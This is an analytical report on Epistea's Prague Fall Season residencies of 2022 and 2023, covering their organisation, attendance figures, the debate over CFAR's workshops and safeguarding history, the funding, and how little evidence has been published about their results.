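# The Prague Fall Season and its residency: aims, participants and lessons

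## What was the Prague Fall Season, and who took part in 2022?

The Prague Fall Season was a programme of residencies, visits and events that Epistea, an organisation in Prague, ran in autumn 2022 and again in autumn 2023. For about three months, people from abroad lived in the city and worked from the same house, called Fixed Point. The organisers aimed their invitation at two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and rationality. EA's members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and carry them out, and their causes include animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI. People in the rationality community work on how to form accurate beliefs and make good decisions, which they often call "epistemics". Both communities have their biggest hubs in England and the San Francisco Bay Area.

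The first season was open to most of the causes these people care about, including AI safety, and some residents arrived without a fixed project. This made it quite different from a research fellowship and from the 2023 residency, which Epistea reserved for teams working on rationality.

### Epistea and ACS

Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to do research and teaching on rationality. That summer they held an experimental workshop in Prague. According to Epistea, they tried out ideas about how groups reason and coordinate, along with formats borrowed from experiential education. They planned more workshops for 2020, but the pandemic prevented these, and most of the original staff left.

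In 2022 Irena Kotíková, an experienced event organiser and former chair of the Czech EA association, was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an organisation to receive and manage the money for her upcoming projects. So she and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea as an umbrella organisation under her leadership. Since then, as Epistea explained in May 2023, it has run some projects itself and supported others with services such as accounting, visas, travel booking and event staff. The season and the house are among the projects it runs itself.

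The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, or ACS, is one of the groups it supports. ACS has its academic home at Charles University in Prague and researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed its core when it started in 2022. Much alignment research focuses on the boundary between one AI system and its developers, and leaves the boundaries with politics, markets and other AI systems for later. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, the founders bet that the problems at these boundaries interact strongly. For instance, an AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people would probably also change politics. One of their first topics was "hierarchical agency", the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up, such as a company and its employees. Game theory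 has a lot of mathematics for agents on the same level, such as two rival companies, but no comparably good formalism for this relation.

ACS was connected to the season only through Epistea's support for the group and through Kulveit, who had a role in both. MATS's *Jan Kulveit* lists him as a co-founder and principal investigator of ACS, and he was one of the season's two advisers. Kotíková led a team of six, which included neither Kulveit nor Gavenčiak. The organisers did mention the new alignment group when they listed Prague's attractions, which suggests that they saw it as a reason to visit.

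### What the organisers meant by a season

The organisers used "season" to mean a limited period in which many people with shared interests agree to live and work in one place. They credited the idea to Elizabeth Garrett, their other adviser, who applied it both to communities and to phases of a person's life. Kotíková also described the personal version in a 2023 talk about the project at EAGxBerlin, an EA conference. According to *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a set of lecture notes on that talk, her example was someone who concentrates on a career for a while, then health, then friendships, because nobody can optimise all of them at once.

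For communities, the argument is mostly about coordination. Suppose fifty people live in thirty cities and would do better work near each other. Hardly any of them would gain by moving alone, but if somebody names a city and a range of months, each can go there expecting to meet the others. The organisers said on the Prague Fall Season (2022) website that the events planned for that autumn made Prague a "Schelling point", a game theory term for an option that people choose without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it too.

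They conceded that something like this already happens around the big EA conferences in London and San Francisco, when visitors add their own meetings and side events. But those gatherings last days, nobody tells visitors that staying longer might be worthwhile, and there are few desks or other arrangements for those who would like to. A season was supposed to encourage people to stay longer and give them somewhere to work.

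A season gives participants some months of a hub's density without requiring them to emigrate, as a permanent hub would. The organisers hoped other places would hold seasons at other times of year, and suggested a couple of months in the Bay Area, possibly in winter. They thought people who travel a lot might then fly less, if a fair number of cities joined in.

This has a drawback, which Kotíková's comparison with ordinary local EA groups shows. A local group usually belongs to a university, city or country and meets all year. It has a stable core and takes in newcomers slowly, so its members have time to develop shared norms. Most people at the start of a season lack that common background, and the season ends about when they have acquired some.

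### From a weekend conference to twelve weeks

The season was directly prompted by EAGxPrague, a conference held from 13 to 15 May 2022. Its organisers advertised it as the first in-person EA conference in a non-English-speaking country for over three years. Kotíková, who posts on the EA Forum as IrenaK, later recalled about 450 registrations and about 410 attendees. Largely the same team then took on the season. They had liked the energy of the event and thought it a shame that everyone was in town only for a weekend, so they decided in May to run a twelve-week season, which opened in September.

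Besides good memories of the conference, Kotíková mentioned in the talk that people had praised Prague as a location, that the philosopher William MacAskill had encouraged thinking big, and that funding was available, at first with the FTX Foundation in mind. The foundation was the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November, in the middle of the season. Kotíková wanted an alternative to Oxford and the Bay Area that had a different culture and was easier to reach from mainland Europe.

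On the website, the organisers called Prague a "second-tier EA Hub", smaller than London or the Bay Area but at least comparable to probably any other city in continental Europe. They counted around 20 people working full-time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and about a hundred in the wider EA and rationality communities. The continental comparison looks doubtful, because people in Berlin responded with a quick headcount and found more than 30 working full-time there. Still, the season needed a local community big enough to host visitors, not the largest one, and there had been a shared workspace in Prague for years.

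Prague was also cheaper to live in than the established hubs. EU citizens could work there freely, and citizens of many other countries could stay without a visa for three months, the length of the residency. The organisers described the local culture as saner and more grounded, and suggested that people who wanted more ambition and upheaval would be better off in California.

### What Epistea offered

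There were several ways to take part. The residency was the most substantial, and it required an application. Residents could stay for up to three months between September and November. The Prague Fall Season website promised them:

- a stipend
- reimbursement of travel, accommodation and other relocation costs
- a desk at Fixed Point
- introductions to local people and organisations
- a place in the season's events, such as the CFAR workshops described below
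- a retreat near Prague with the other residents

The notes on Kotíková's talk add administrative help and a coaching programme with the coach Tee Barnett.

The organisers had three sorts of applicant in mind: remote workers who wanted a change of scenery, people who needed some stimulus before starting a project or making a big decision, and people who simply wanted to spend the autumn among like-minded people. None of these descriptions includes a deliverable. Using the three months to decide against a career change was a good use of the residency as advertised, so a count of papers or new organisations would capture only part of what the residency was for.

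Everyone else could apply for a desk or a visit of up to two weeks, or attend a single event. The website also advertised about 13 jobs at EA-related projects in Prague, so the season was partly a recruiting effort.

Fixed Point is a house by a park in Vinohrady, a central district of Prague. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) describes five floors with up to 50 workstations, a common room for 60 people, meeting rooms, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room and a garden. The house had room for 70 to 80 people to work at a time, counting sofas and other casual spots. Epistea set it up for the season, and both were new in 2022. The house is named after the fixed-point theorems of mathematics, which, the organisers explained, turn up in almost every field that people there work on.

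### Who came

According to the lecture notes, the first season had 27 residents, who stayed 9.2 weeks on average. They worked on AI safety, animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness, community building, operations and communications, among other things. Some had a specific project and others were exploring. The notes don't break down the residents by field, so the share who worked on AI safety is unknown.

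Epistea (2023) gave the number as 25 "long-term residents" when it announced the second season. Perhaps two of the 27 stayed too briefly to count as long-term, or one of the figures is a mistake.

The visitor figures are further apart:

| What was counted in 2022 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Long- and short-term visitors whom the organisers tracked | about 150 | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
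| International visitors, besides the residents | over 300 | Epistea, announcing the 2023 season |
| People who visited Fixed Point during the season | 350 | Epistea, describing the house |
| People who joined the season's Slack, a group chat service | about 357 | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
| Most people in the house at one time | about 55 to 60 | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |

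These figures need not contradict each other. A Slack workspace could include staff and Prague locals, who wouldn't count as international visitors. The 150 may be the people who applied for a desk or registered a stay, while the 300 may also include those who came only for an event. The numbers roughly fit, since the 150 tracked visitors and the 137 participants in the CFAR workshops add up to 287, and a few dozen guests at other events would bring the total past 300. This is a guess, and some people probably belong to more than one group. One can say with some confidence that a few hundred people had contact with the season and that a few dozen were involved for an extended period.

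The organisers had aimed for an average of 30 to 60 additional people on longer stays and a few hundred on short ones. They seem to have met the short-stay target, unless the 150 is the right number to use. The residents alone fell short of the longer-stay target. There were 27 of them, and at 9.2 weeks each that makes about 19 present in a typical week of a thirteen-week autumn. But some of the tracked visitors also stayed for longer periods, and a dozen or so at a time would have been enough to reach 30. The peak of 55 to 60 people in the house doesn't show whether the target was met, since it may include staff and locals and describes the busiest moment. Attendance rose from September to a peak, then fell towards December.

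The organisers tracked over 70 events, workshops and meetups, or roughly five a week. These included AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI safety research, a retreat for organisers of EA groups in Eastern Europe, and regular meetups, small discussion groups and parties. The biggest draw was a series of workshops held well outside the city.

### The CFAR workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is an American organisation that has taught thinking and decision techniques since the early 2010s. It had held no workshops for almost three years because of the pandemic, and it chose the Czech Republic for its return. Kotíková and John Steidley organised four workshops, which took place between late September and late November in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. According to the lecture notes, the workshops had 137 participants, or about 34 each, and 19 staff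 and instructors. In total, that is about five times as many people as the residency had.

Each workshop was a four-and-a-half-day residential retreat. CFAR had taken some of its techniques from academic psychology, adapted others and invented the rest. In Double Crux, which it invented, two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. The organisers called the 2022 version experimental. Earlier workshops had started from problems in participants' lives, known as "bugs", but this time the instructors wanted to begin by asking people what they wanted. Attendance was free, mainly because the team did not want to treat participants as customers, but also because the material was new.

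In *2022 Czech Workshops*, Kingsley (2025) called the series a success that taught participants and staff a good deal and helped CFAR settle the direction of its later programmes. This brief account is CFAR's own, written to fill a gap in the history on its website, and it includes no survey results.

### The dispute over CFAR's past

On the EA Forum post announcing the workshops, a commenter whom others addressed as Gregory told people, "for heaven's sake, just don't go." He objected to how CFAR had, some years earlier, handled a man it had allowed to work with teenagers at a summer camp. CFAR had published an account of its mistakes, acknowledging that it had paid too little attention to safety and had inadequate safeguards. Gregory thought there was little evidence of improvement since. He also argued that CFAR's candour did not settle whether it should keep running intensive residential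 retreats, where people make themselves vulnerable. A doctor who frankly describes a series of grossly incompetent errors, he argued, may still have to give up medicine.

A past participant disagreed and thought CFAR had messed up very badly but could still be useful. A substantial fraction of leading EAs had reported getting value from its workshops, and the commenter was still using what they had learned there about five years before. The commenter also thought the comparison with doctors was wrong, because medical errors regularly kill people, whereas nobody bans a film director or a start-up founder for a run of failures. They placed overnight events about psychology somewhere between medicine and these other fields.

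Gregory replied that the quality of the workshops was beside the point, because useless workshops would only lose people a few days and some money. He said that most jobs involving other people include a few tasks, usually to do with safeguarding, where almost no failure is acceptable. For example, he thought a teacher shouldn't lose their job for writing poor lesson plans, but probably should for letting an assistant try to take a pupil away from a school trip. Another critic raised the most serious allegation, that CFAR had let the man invite a minor to Burning Man and had not banned him from its events even then. The minor declined, but the critic saw no reason to give CFAR credit for that luck.

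Someone from CFAR replied that several staff members had stepped in at the time and would almost certainly have prevented the trip. CFAR had since stopped running programmes for minors. The same person added that adults should not count on CFAR to vet its environment particularly carefully, and that for many adults this would not decide whether they attended. In describing the terms honestly, they conceded a good part of the critics' case.

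Kotíková, one of the two people running the workshops, replied that the warning was fair. She said that today's CFAR was quite different as far as she could tell, but declined to argue that case on CFAR's behalf. She worked on its programmes as a developer and was running this project with other developers and a couple of core staff. She said the team knew the history ("we see the skulls") and believed it could do better, and that people and organisations generally deserve second chances. The organisers would reduce the risks as far as they reasonably could, she said, and participants would decide whether to trust them.

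Another commenter asked what safeguards there were, such as a code of conduct or named people to take concerns to, and pointed out that agreeing to attend an event without safeguards is very different from agreeing to attend one with them. This seems to be the right question, because Kotíková's appeal to participants' own judgement works only if they know what they are judging. In her reply, she gave an assurance of care but named no specific measures. None of the accounts of the 2022 workshops mentions a serious incident. A year later, Kotíková attributed the absence of major problems in the season as a whole partly to luck.

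## What did the organisers learn, and what did they change in 2023?

Kotíková's talk at EAGxBerlin is the team's fullest account of what was hard about the first season. It is known through *A New Model for Global Community Building*, whose unsigned notes are by a third party, so some of the wording and emphasis may not be Kotíková's. The organisers don't seem to have published their own retrospective. Epistea did write one after its much shorter 2019 workshop, explaining what it had tried, why, and what it learned.

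### Four months to launch

The team decided on the season in May 2022 and opened it in September. According to the notes, they knew about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and accepted the tight schedule anyway. They chose to launch imperfectly and learn from the result rather than wait a year and a half for a more polished start, which they saw as the alternative. A delay of a few months would have missed the autumn, and the next one was sixteen months after the decision.

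This looks like a sensible choice for most purposes. Another year of planning probably wouldn't have told them much about what residents want, and they would have had to raise money after FTX's bankruptcy, when Epistea lacked long-term funding even with a completed season behind it. But the argument is weaker for mistakes that could hurt someone. The team can fix its reimbursement process after a late payment annoys a resident, but if nobody has agreed how to handle complaints, somebody may be hurt before the team learns what to change.

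The schedule was harder to keep because the team was starting the season, the rebuilt Epistea and Fixed Point at the same time. These depended on each other, because residents needed an organisation that could pay them and the events needed a usable house. Kotíková said that the workload was intense and that something always had to be given lower priority. Much of this work did not have to be repeated in 2023, since the house and the organisation already existed.

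The organisers also wanted the house to be intellectually stimulating, but found this hard to sustain with such a mixed and changing group, a difficulty that was likely to return every year. Kotíková defines community building as creating opportunities for people to meet, learn and make new things. Sharing a workspace provides most of the opportunities to meet. But someone who works on animal welfare and someone who works on forecasting can have lunch together for weeks without helping each other's projects much, and if one of them leaves after ten days, they may never find out whether they could have. Kotíková concluded that organisers have to work actively to make the house stimulating, and can't rely on the shared space to do it.

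### What Kotíková recommended

Her first piece of advice to other organisers was to set up invoicing, reimbursements, policies and tracking systems before people arrive. These tasks seem secondary and are easy to put off, but they take far more time once the programme is running. The 2022 residency created a lot of this administrative work because Epistea had promised to reimburse the costs of 27 people.

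She also recommended that organisers write down their norms to reduce misunderstandings, since people who have all just arrived don't share any yet. These norms would cover everything from cleaning schedules to how people should treat each other, including policies on "community health", EA's term for dealing with problems such as conflict and harassment.

In this part of the talk she admitted that Epistea had been lucky to avoid major problems and had not been fully prepared for them. If luck played a large part, the season's lack of serious incidents is weak evidence that the precautions Kotíková had promised CFAR's critics were good.

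Organisers should also tell residents early what they expect of them and what the programme will provide. This is the only one of her lessons that the notes link directly to feedback from residents, who had wanted more guidance and clarity. That isn't surprising, since Epistea had invited people who wanted to think about their careers or just spend the autumn in good company. Such residents can't easily tell in week six whether they are using the time well. A regular conversation about each person's plans might have been enough guidance, without requiring a deliverable.

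Her last piece of advice was that organisers should look after themselves. They are constantly around people, paying attention to everyone's needs and to tensions in the group, which she described as emotional labour. She recommended breaks, time alone, clear responsibilities and firm boundaries. This matters more for a season than for a conference, because organisers can rest after a conference weekend, but someone who is worn out by the middle of October still has half the season left.

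Kotíková ended by encouraging EAs and rationalists to balance their habit of careful analysis with action. She thought they should form a hypothesis and ask for feedback, but still do something. This is in slight tension with several lessons about preparing better, but the two are compatible if the preparation is quick. A reimbursement form and a basic code of conduct take days to write, so the team could probably have had both by September without putting off the season for a year.

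### From open-ended stays to project teams

Epistea called the first season a successful pilot and announced a second, from 1 September to 10 December 2023. Its main programme was the ten-week Epistea Residency, for teams with a project on rationality or epistemics. Epistea believed that research on new rationality methods had slowed and become neglected as the community turned to direct work on AI risk. Concern about AI was also part of the motivation, because Epistea thought that many potential problems in the transition to powerful AI depend on how clearly people can think, especially in groups.

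The suggested projects included work on the mathematical foundations of rationality, an AI tool to help two people through a Double Crux, a textbook, a series of videos and new workshops. Epistea compared the residency to two AI alignment fellowships: MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other sciences. The 2022 residency had been much less structured than either.

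| | 2022 residency | 2023 residency |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Individuals | Teams of 3 to 5; Epistea would suggest teammates to people who applied alone |
| Field | Most EA and rationality causes | Rationality and epistemics, including group rationality |
| Result | None required | A finished output or a project milestone |
| Length | Up to three months | Ten weeks, from 18 September to 25 November |
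| Work on the project | No stated minimum | At least 20 hours a week |
| Guidance | Optional coaching | Optional coaching, plus mentors for each team's project |
| Money | Stipend, travel, accommodation and other relocation costs | Possibly travel, accommodation and salaries, if Epistea found the funding |

Epistea attributed three of the changes to feedback and its own experience. It narrowed the scope of the whole season, asked participants to help pay for the house, and invited outside organisers to hold their events as part of the season. Because Epistea gave both reasons for all three changes, it's unclear which ones participants had asked for.

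Epistea also said that the support it offered the new teams was a response to feedback from the 2022 participants. The mentors seem to be the most direct response to residents who had wanted more guidance. By July there were seven tentative mentors, including Kulveit and Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR. Each team would also get its own office space, daily lunches and help with travel bookings.

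The team format, the required output and the minimum hours also fit Kotíková's lessons, though Epistea did not present them that way. They would help with the problems she described, because people who have to finish something know what is expected of them, and people in the same field have more to discuss over lunch. But Epistea could easily have had other reasons. Funders find it easier to judge a programme that produces something, and the fellowships Epistea named as comparisons are also built around projects. If Epistea thought rationality was neglected, it had a reason to narrow the field regardless of what happened in 2022.

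It is less clear whether Epistea followed the advice on norms. Its announcements for 2023 don't mention a code of conduct or a contact person for concerns, but it may have given these to residents directly, which would be normal.

The schedule was tight again. Epistea had planned to open applications in June and settle admissions in early July, but it opened applications around the start of July and extended the deadline to 24 July. It promised answers by the beginning of August, which left successful applicants about seven weeks to arrange a ten-week stay in Prague. One person who had heard nothing for over a month asked publicly whether their expression of interest had arrived.

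There were a few similar slips when Epistea (2023) opened applications for short visits. The links to the form didn't work at first, and the form gave a limit of ten days, which the organisers said was a mistake. They corrected the links and the form when people pointed out the errors. Two people also asked where to find a calendar of events. These problems were minor, but the admin and communication that Kotíková had stressed evidently remained difficult in the second year, even though the team no longer had to set up a house and rebuild an organisation at the same time.

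In that announcement, Epistea expected 30 residents, the top of its target range of 20 to 30 and slightly more than in 2022. Epistea made this estimate before the residency began, so it doesn't show how many people came or stayed to the end.

### Who paid

It is unclear whether the season ever received the FTX Foundation money that the organisers initially hoped for. In their accounts, they do not blame FTX's collapse for any problem in 2022 or any change in 2023.

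FTX money did reach another project of Kotíková's. According to *ESPR should return the FTX funded chateau*, a post on the EA Forum, the foundation sent 107 million Czech crowns (over four million dollars) to buy and run a chateau in the village of Hostačov. The money came about four months before FTX crashed and went through the association behind the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Kotíková had applied for it to set up an international education centre. Writing on the EA Forum as IrenaK, she said that a separate organisation owned the property, and that she knew of no legal way to return the money that would reliably get it to FTX's customers. According to the post, she was ready to return it if asked. Neither she nor the post connects this grant with the season's budget.

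As of May 2023, Epistea had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and on overhead fees from the projects it supported. It called this "not ideal" and asked for a long-term funder. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to pay for part of the residency, but teams would have to apply to CFAR separately. Epistea encouraged people to apply even if they needed funding to come, and hoped to know more by late July. It had no discretionary money for short-term visitors.

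In 2023 Epistea also began moving Fixed Point from subsidised desks to a paid membership. It set the price at 880 euros a month, based on what the house cost to run. Members got their own desk with access at any hour, lunches, snacks and the use of meeting rooms. Epistea offered discounts to students, people with unstable incomes and others who needed them. All 50 desks at full price would have brought in 44,000 euros a month, but with discounts and empty desks the real income must have been lower. Epistea was also looking for donors to the house.

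Ten weeks at the full price would cost about 2,000 euros, before rent. The residents' package included workspace and lunches, so the price mainly affected other visitors, and it probably changed who could come. One commenter on *Announcing the Prague Fall Season*, the 2022 invitation on the EA Forum, led a small group far from any hub and had applied for the residency to spend some time fully immersed in an EA environment. In 2023, someone like that would have needed a rationality project to become a resident. As a visitor, they would have had to pay for the trip and probably part of the price of a desk.

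Another commenter on the same invitation had worried that subsidised hubs might waste money by luring people away from other hubs, as American states do when they outbid one another for companies. They assumed that a smaller hub like Prague would mostly attract people from nearby and people without a hub, and suggested giving people without a hub priority for residencies. Someone who knew the Prague community well replied that it had existed for years and that the season mostly made it more visible. They also argued that a movement with several hubs is more robust, for instance if it became a target in America's culture wars. Cost sharing reduces the risk of a bidding war, since visitors who pay their own way have less reason to come just for the subsidy. But it also favours people with money or a generous employer, who are probably not those who most need a temporary hub.

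Epistea did find a substantial grant in the second half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises grant recommendations for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, listed $229,000 from Tallinn to Epistea through a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants. A full Fixed Point would have earned roughly that much from memberships in five months. The grant was for general support, so Epistea could have spent it on the season, the house or its staff, and the listing doesn't show how it divided the money.

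### After 2023

Epistea was still receiving grants on behalf of other groups in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists several for each year from 2024, such as $505,000 in 2024 for the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. In 2026 the grants through Epistea totalled about $2 million, with around two thirds for ACS and most of the rest for Simplex, an AI safety research group. The ACS money that year went to "Epistea US", so Epistea now seems to have an American branch. In the first half of 2022 the fund had recommended $425,000 through Epistea, all for ACS. PIBBSS, whose 2023 grant had gone through Epistea, was receiving grants through its own organisation by 2025.

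None of the fund's grants from 2024 to 2026 is for a Prague season, Fixed Point or Epistea's general support. This is only weak evidence that the seasons stopped, because Epistea may have had other donors and could use its overhead fees. It is unclear whether there was a third season or whether Fixed Point is still open.

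## How much evidence is there that it worked?

There is good evidence that a lot happened in the 2022 season, a little that people enjoyed it, and almost none about what it achieved. A residency can be busy and pleasant even if everyone does the work they would have done at home, and a badly run one can still introduce two people who go on to start something important. To judge whether the season was worth its cost, we would need to know which research, jobs and collaborations wouldn't have happened without it.

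Nearly all the published figures measure activity, such as the 27 residents, the few hundred visitors and the 70-odd events. *A New Model for Global Community Building* reports an average stay of 9.2 weeks, which is slightly more informative. Residents could stay for up to three months, so the average suggests that most didn't leave early. But they had a stipend and paid accommodation, which are good reasons to stay even if the work is going badly.

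Epistea mentioned feedback from participants when it announced the second season, but doesn't seem to have published it. The only feedback Kotíková passed on in her talk was that residents wanted clearer guidance. Funders may have seen more. CFAR's preliminary commitment to the 2023 residency and Jaan Tallinn's grant to Epistea suggest that some well-informed people thought the organisation worth supporting, though neither shows what they thought of the first season's results.

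CFAR's verdict on its four workshops is similar. Kingsley credited them with keeping CFAR's public workshops going after the long break. If true, that is a real result for CFAR. CFAR had held one or two workshops in the Czech Republic each year from 2017 to 2020, but as of September 2025, it had not held another of its main workshops there since the 2022 series. There could be many reasons for this, including money, so it is weak evidence about how good the workshops were.

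### Results that residents credit to the season

A few web searches found no paper, post, tool or career move that a resident from either year credits to the season. This is only weak evidence that there were none. Researchers often thank a residency in a paper's acknowledgements or on a personal page, where a general search can miss it. Someone who decided in October 2022 to change jobs may also never have written about it.

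The lack of visible results is more surprising for 2023, when Epistea required each team to finish something or reach a milestone. Epistea expected 30 residents, which would have made six to ten teams. Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023) listed posts, papers, courses, tools, workshops and new techniques as suitable outputs, and people usually make such things public. If the residency went to plan, there should be at least six. A page naming the teams and linking to their work would take an afternoon to write and would be more useful than all the attendance figures.

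### What participants said

The clearest public praise from a 2022 participant is a comment under Epistea's announcement of Fixed Point. The commenter, who had since become a "Research Nomad", moving between places to work, called the house "by far, the best office space I've been to" and added that nobody was paying them to say so. They also liked the large park five minutes away, which was good for walking and talking, and the cheap restaurants and many good cafés nearby.

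This person had other offices to compare it with, and there is no reason to doubt that they meant it. But they volunteered the comment under an advertisement for the house, where people who had disliked the place had little reason to write. The comment shows that at least one person had a very good time, but not how many did. The commenter also wrote about the building and the neighbourhood, and didn't mention what they had worked on that autumn or whether it went better than it would have elsewhere. They later said that they had spent a year going to nearly every EA residency and programme they could find, then a year out of touch with EA, and were thinking of giving it one last chance. So even a delighted participant may not stay in the field, and a survey in the last week of a season couldn't have picked this up.

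Another testimonial links the house, Fixed Point, to a specific piece of work. Nora and Dusan (2024) ran PIBBSS, an AI alignment fellowship, and reviewed its 2023 round in *Retrospective*. They quoted a fellow who had found Fixed Point very good for productivity and had written most of a paper of over 70 pages there in about six weeks. However, the fellow was in Prague with PIBBSS, mostly before the 2023 season opened on 1 September, so the quotation is better evidence for the house than for the season. The PIBBSS organisers also chose which quotations to publish.

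### Did Prague only draw people from other hubs?

Even if residents did good work in Prague, they might otherwise have done the same work in another city. A commenter on the 2022 invitation raised this concern, comparing hubs to American states bidding for companies, but doubted that it was happening in practice. If hubs only attract people from one another, donors pay for a lot of moving without increasing the number of people who work together.

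The person who knew the Prague community well had replied that it was already established. That fairly corrects the idea that the season was an attempt to found a hub, but it does little to answer the objection, because an established hub can also draw people away from other places.

Their other argument, that several hubs are more robust than one, is better. They were thinking less of a physical catastrophe than of social effects, such as a culture-war backlash. If this is right, moving some people out of the biggest hubs is useful even when the total number of people in hubs stays the same. But a resident who goes home after nine weeks adds little to Prague's long-term strength. The argument works best for people who stayed after the season or took one of the jobs the organisers advertised, and it is unclear how many did.

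The applicant who led a small, remote EA group gave the most direct answer to the concern that Prague takes people from other hubs. They wanted a temporary stay and didn't expect to move to Prague, and no other hub loses anyone when someone like this comes. Short stays also limit the loss in other cases, since someone from London is away for only nine weeks.

Epistea could have tested the objection by asking on the application form where applicants lived and what they would do that autumn if they didn't get a place. The objection is strong if most residents came from London or the Bay Area and would have done the same work there, but weak if most would have worked alone or not started their project. People are not very good at predicting what they would do, so it would help to ask again a year later, and to ask the same of applicants who narrowly missed a place or had to turn one down.

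This comparison would still be crude with only 27 residents. If eight of them had changed careers after a year, against four in a comparison group of the same size, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the results could be useful without being statistically significant. For example, it would be quite informative if nobody could name anything they would have done differently.

### The argument about measurement

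In 2023, people argued on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, about how to tell whether the new residency was working. One person, commenting on Epistea's call for applications, warned of a familiar failure in this field, that a school can teach for years without anybody checking whether its students get better at anything. Another commenter described this as a problem of rationality education and self-improvement schools. The first commenter wanted participants to finish by demonstrating concretely how they had become stronger, and wanted to see whether others who did the same training improved too.

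Another person agreed that the danger was real but thought that demanding quick, visible results could eliminate many valuable things. Their biggest improvements included being able to take a moral stand while people yelled at them and to think quickly while anxious. They considered these gains measurable, but could trace them only partly, if at all, to any one thing they had done. They thought they would be much worse off if they had dropped everything they couldn't justify within a few months, though they conceded that a good part of what they dropped would have been worthless.

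A third commenter was fairly confident that the mentors understood the problem, but advised against aiming to be measurably stronger within about two months. In their experience, the methods that work raise the growth rate of something hard to measure, for example from 15% to 80% a year.

If the faster growth begins on the first day of a ten-week residency, a participant will have improved by about 12% by the last day, instead of the 3% they would have managed anyway. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in something hard to measure. But after a year they would be 57% ahead of where they would have been, and after three years almost four times as good as they would have been. So if the commenter is right, ten weeks is too early to look, but the effect should be obvious later. That is a strong reason to follow people up after a year or more rather than not measure at all.

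The exchange ended with one person asking how people should tell whether the programme is useful if short-term gains are the wrong signal. They added that without an answer, the residency would put off the very people who care about evidence. Nobody replied. Part of an answer is to follow up later, and to ask people who know the participants as well as the participants themselves. But neither helps someone who has to decide in July whether to spend ten weeks in Prague. Their best evidence would have been what had happened to the 2022 residents, and Epistea hadn't published that.

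The required outputs also didn't settle whether participants' thinking would improve, which was the commenters' main question. The outputs would be useful evidence that people had worked, but a team can write a good textbook on rationality without becoming more rational.

### What PIBBSS measured

PIBBSS is a useful comparison because it was about the same size and length as the season's residency, and Epistea supported it. Its organisers published reviews of both their 2022 and 2023 fellowships. For 2022, when it had 20 fellows and 14 mentors over 12 weeks, PIBBSS gave these estimates:

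| Outcome in 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Fellows who made interesting progress on a promising research programme | at least 6 to 10 of 20 |
| Fellows who gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment | at least 11 to 15 of 20 |
| Fellows on whom the programme had a significant counterfactual effect | 12 of 20 |
| Long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors | 3 to 5 |
| Mentors who found it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative | 8 of the 10 who answered |

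Most of these are the organisers' own judgements, made while they were applying for money to run the fellowship again. "Interesting progress" is subjective, and there was no comparison group. The mentors' survey is a bit more independent. Ten of the 14 mentors answered, and six of them said the fellowship was strictly better than what they would otherwise have done. The four who didn't answer may have been less enthusiastic.

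The estimate of 12 fellows rests largely on many of them having known little or nothing about AI risk before. This makes the counterfactual fairly easy to argue, since a biologist who had never thought about AI alignment probably wouldn't have spent that summer on it. Epistea couldn't have used the same argument for most of its residents, because it had invited people who were already in the EA and rationality communities. It would have had the harder task of showing that they did better work in Prague.

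PIBBSS also thought that fellows had shared too little of their progress in writing by the end of the summer, partly because academics prefer to wait until they have a proper paper. Fellows with little research experience struggled and would have liked more structure, much like the residents in Prague. PIBBSS said it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would keep working on alignment.

In 2023, the organisers asked fellows for reports at the start, middle and end, and finished with a public symposium that drew about 170 people. Nora and Dusan thought the reports had increased the amount and quality of the research. Their review lists a project for each of the 18 fellows and notes that one submitted no written work. Readers can look up the other projects and judge them for themselves. Gabriel Weil, for example, published a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks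 from AI. Other fellows joined AI safety organisations or taught university courses on the subject. One fellow said in the final survey that they had worked seriously with seven people they would not otherwise have worked with, five on research and two on engineering.

The 2023 review is weaker on numbers. The organisers believed that the programme had led more fellows to move into AI risk research than the year before, but didn't say how many. They also quoted some very flattering predictions, which aren't results. One mentor, for example, gave a fellow a 20% chance of coming to "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment". Still, these two reviews contain far more about results than anything Epistea has published about its seasons. The list of projects would have been the easiest part for Epistea to copy, at least for the 2023 teams.

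### A rough estimate of the cost

Epistea doesn't seem to have published what the residency cost either, but its figures allow a rough estimate for the workspace, lunches and other membership benefits. In 2022, 27 residents stayed for an average of 9.2 weeks, which makes about 248 resident-weeks, or 57 months. At the 880 euros a month that Epistea charged for membership in 2023, that comes to about 50,000 euros.

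The workspace estimate is probably a small part of the total cost. It leaves out stipends, travel, accommodation, the retreat, coaching, setting up the house, and any empty desks. Stipends alone could easily have cost more than the workspace. It is unclear how much Epistea paid in stipends, but at the $3,000 a month that PIBBSS gave its fellows in 2022, 57 months would cost about $170,000.

Salaries were a further cost. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors in May 2023, though they also worked on the house and on other groups' projects. For comparison, the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship needed about one and a half full-time organisers for its 18 fellows.

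A total cost of 300,000 euros for the 2022 residency, or about 11,000 euros per resident, therefore seems plausible, but it could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If three of the 27 residents went on to do valuable work that they wouldn't have done otherwise, the residency cost 100,000 euros for each of them, which could be good or poor value depending on the work. The number of such residents could be zero or ten, so a follow-up survey would reduce the uncertainty much more than a full set of accounts.
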